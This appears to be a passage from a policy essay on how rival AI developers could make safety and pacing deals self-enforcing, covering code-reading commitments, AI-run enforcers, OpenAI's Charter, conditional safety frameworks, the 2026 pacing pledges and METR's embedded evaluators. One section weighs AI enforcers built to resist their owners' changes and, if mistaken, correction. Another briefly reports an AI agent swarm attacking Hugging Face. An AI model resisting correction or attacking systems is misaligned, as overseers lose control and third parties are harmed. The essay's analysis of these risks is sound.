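These methods all rely on a reaction after someone has cheated. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a kind of game that doesn't need one. Each player chooses a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Suppose Aster and Birch both use a program that respects the limit if the other program is identical, and races if it isn't. If Birch substitutes a program that cheats, Aster's program detects the difference and races from the start. Birch can't cheat while Aster holds back, so the deal can survive even if there is only one round.

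*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) extends this idea to AI systems that can make commitments at different times and learn about each other before bargaining. In its example, an AI called Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would give in. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Alice gets everything against a program that always gives in, gets half against a copy of her own program, and fights a program that insists on 70%.

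Reliable commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it. If Aster's and Birch's systems each commit to carrying out a threat unless they get at least 60%, both will carry out their threats, although each would have preferred an even split. Each side is tempted to commit first so that the other has to adapt. One defence is to stop receiving information about the other side's commitments, so that it gains nothing by making them early. But if both sides do this, neither will find out in time that their commitments clash.

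A reader's comment on the model suggests commitments that do less damage when they conflict. Each side demands 51% and destroys anything the other takes above 49%. It also destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. If both do this, each ends up with 47%, and they destroy 6% of the total instead of all of it.

The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, which is the hardest condition for companies to meet. Forethought discusses AI systems that would retaliate after a breach even if this no longer benefited their owner. These would resemble the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack, but would respond in proportion to the breach. Each side could also install a system able to damage its owner's operations if the owner broke the deal. Aster would then have to check that Birch's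 system worked as described, that Birch couldn't replace it, and that Birch had no project beyond the system's reach.

An AI system that enforces the deal against Birch's later wishes has to resist Birch's attempts to change the system. If it has misunderstood the deal, it will also resist attempts to correct it. Whether it understands the deal depends on the safety methods that Aster and Birch disagree about. Aster thinks those methods have a 90% chance of failing on the next generation of models, so it shouldn't trust one of those models to hand over control after a failure. The companies would be safer with a simple program that today's engineers can check completely, such as one that releases passwords when an agreed examiner signs a report, although it couldn't judge whether Birch had broken a vague promise.

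### An enforcer that both sides build

Forethought also considers a third party that both sides build together. The United States and China, for instance, could create an impartial military force run by AI systems that are bound to enforce their agreement. In the past, any force strong enough to do this would have been a prime target for capture. Forethought suggests that an AI-run force might be harder to corrupt if both countries designed it and could verify its motives.

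The enforcer would have to stay stronger than either party. If it didn't improve as quickly as Birch's secret project, Birch could eventually ignore it. The enforcer would also have power over people who never agreed to it. Two companies could hardly build an army to enforce their deal, but they could put most of their chips in a jointly run centre that would stop serving a company that cheated. This would work only while neither could buy enough chips elsewhere.

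Rivals can also make themselves harder to separate, as European countries did when they merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib (2025) for the major powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods would hold a deal between great powers together, but is more hopeful than not. It warns that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange to trust.

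### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In practice, AI developers have mostly relied on their reputations. A company that breaks a public promise may lose staff, customers or the goodwill of officials, which makes cheating less attractive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how reputation can work through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote, and Amodei has an interest in the story. It is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the approach works only for practices that recruits can see.

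In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The aim was to prevent a final race that left no time for safety. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

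The promise is contingent, but OpenAI didn't define most of its terms. The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is to success. The suggested trigger is a probability, a judgment no inspector can check. If OpenAI thought a rival had a 60% chance of success, it could claim 45% and keep competing. The Charter also leaves open whether "assisting" would mean lending a few researchers or handing over all of OpenAI's computing power.

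No rival promised OpenAI anything in return, and the promise would be hardest to keep when it took effect. OpenAI would have to give up a race it might still win, to help a project that might soon be so powerful that OpenAI's good reputation would no longer matter. OpenAI is therefore most likely to keep the promise if its leaders believe in it for its own sake.

By 2026, a rival might have argued that the condition in OpenAI's Charter was nearly met. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the AI race. When Amodei called for slower development that September, Altman supported him and promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments, which is not the same as offering to stop competing. OpenAI had also published new principles in April 2026. Because the Charter has no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawing a promise, a rival can't easily tell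 which document would guide OpenAI in a crisis. If OpenAI wants rivals to rely on the promise, it could name an outside panel to judge when the condition is met.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some developers have made their safety rules depend on what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

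Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, revised in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to delay development if its leaders think the company is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

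These clauses resemble retaliation in the Aster and Birch example, because one company's carelessness lets the others become less careful. They protect a cautious company from losing customers to a reckless one, but much of the added risk falls on the public. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more careful than its rival limits the damage. If Aster and Birch both have this rule and both rate their safeguards at 8 out of 10, neither can use the other as an excuse to lower them first. But if a third company releases a similar system with safeguards rated at 3, both may drop to just above 3.

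Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is ahead would complement each other. If both companies agreed that Anthropic was close to success and that the danger was great, Anthropic would slow down and OpenAI would stop competing with it. However, each company decides whether the condition for its own promise has been met, so each could wait for the other to move first. A shared trigger would be more useful, such as a finding by one outside examiner that activated both promises on the same day.

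### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading developers publicly supported slower AI development within nine hours of each other, though they didn't all promise the same thing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted at 7 p.m.

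| Who | What they said | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees | Nothing |
| Amodei | Developers in democracies should limit their pace together | Agreement among companies, some government support, and the US lead over China |
| Altman | OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, and the industry should slow down | No need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting safety work |
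| Musk | "Dario is right" | No specific promise |
| Hassabis | The essay pointed in the right direction | The details still needed work |

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for the change: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. He calls access for evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. In the example of Aster and Birch, on-site evaluators could cut the time it takes to discover cheating from a year to three months, which would be enough to make the deal hold if cheating couldn't produce a decisive lead.

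Amodei argues that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would overtake them. A nine-month lead, for example, would limit the plan's total delay to nine months. He therefore wants governments to seek an agreement with China, though he acknowledges it would be hard to verify.

Critics immediately questioned whether the companies meant their pledges. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their pledges were a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public. A leading company might also welcome a slowdown that preserved its lead. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety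 work to do, a costly delay that at least supported its pledge.

Anthropic kept the promise that didn't depend on anyone else. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work with employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

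METR's new terms with Anthropic are stronger than its old ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR had agreed to write before the terms changed, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto conclusions under the new terms. Anthropic can still redact confidential information.

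The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If Aster and Birch had made control depend on that threshold, they would now be arguing about whether the models had reached it. METR was nevertheless able to publish its disagreement with Anthropic while working in the company's offices.

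A rival would learn less from METR's other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down in return would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the reasons for it.

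Progress on a common pace has been slower. The White House Accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September, doesn't set one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could matter more than the accord's wording, because a company that expects to face the same rivals every few months has more to lose by breaking a promise.

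In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Outsiders will find it much harder to check a promise about speed than one about evaluators. They can ask METR whether it has desks at Anthropic, but, as Berkowitz pointed out, the companies still have to agree on what "slow" means. The lawsuit over the pledges gives them a reason to keep any definition vague.

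### The plan to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried to reach a smaller agreement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they came close to a deal to look for dangers in each other's models. A summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives some of the terms that the companies and their lawyers discussed earlier in 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, through the same kind of API that customers use, and neither would have kept the other's data.

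OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to test each other's AI reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons, according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan's possible explanations include the risks that a tester could use the answers to train a cheaper copy of the model, or could learn where its rival's safeguards break. The draft terms would have reduced both risks, since they excluded unreleased models and banned keeping data.

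Liability is a more convincing explanation, though still a guess. Musk, who has suggested a similar idea, said a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A company can avoid having such a warning on record by refusing to take part. But the fear of liability didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's public models in 2025 and publishing what they found. They may have found it easier to run one exercise than to sign a contract that required more.

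Mutual testing ought to be one of the easiest deals to make self-enforcing. Neither company gains a decisive lead by testing badly, and if one provides poor access, the other can do the same. The plan's failure is therefore a bad sign for more demanding agreements, unless the obstacle was specific to this contract. The companies were still working together on safety in mid-September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). If they try again, they could exchange a few tests at a time and publish the results together, so that either could stop without losing much if the other held back.
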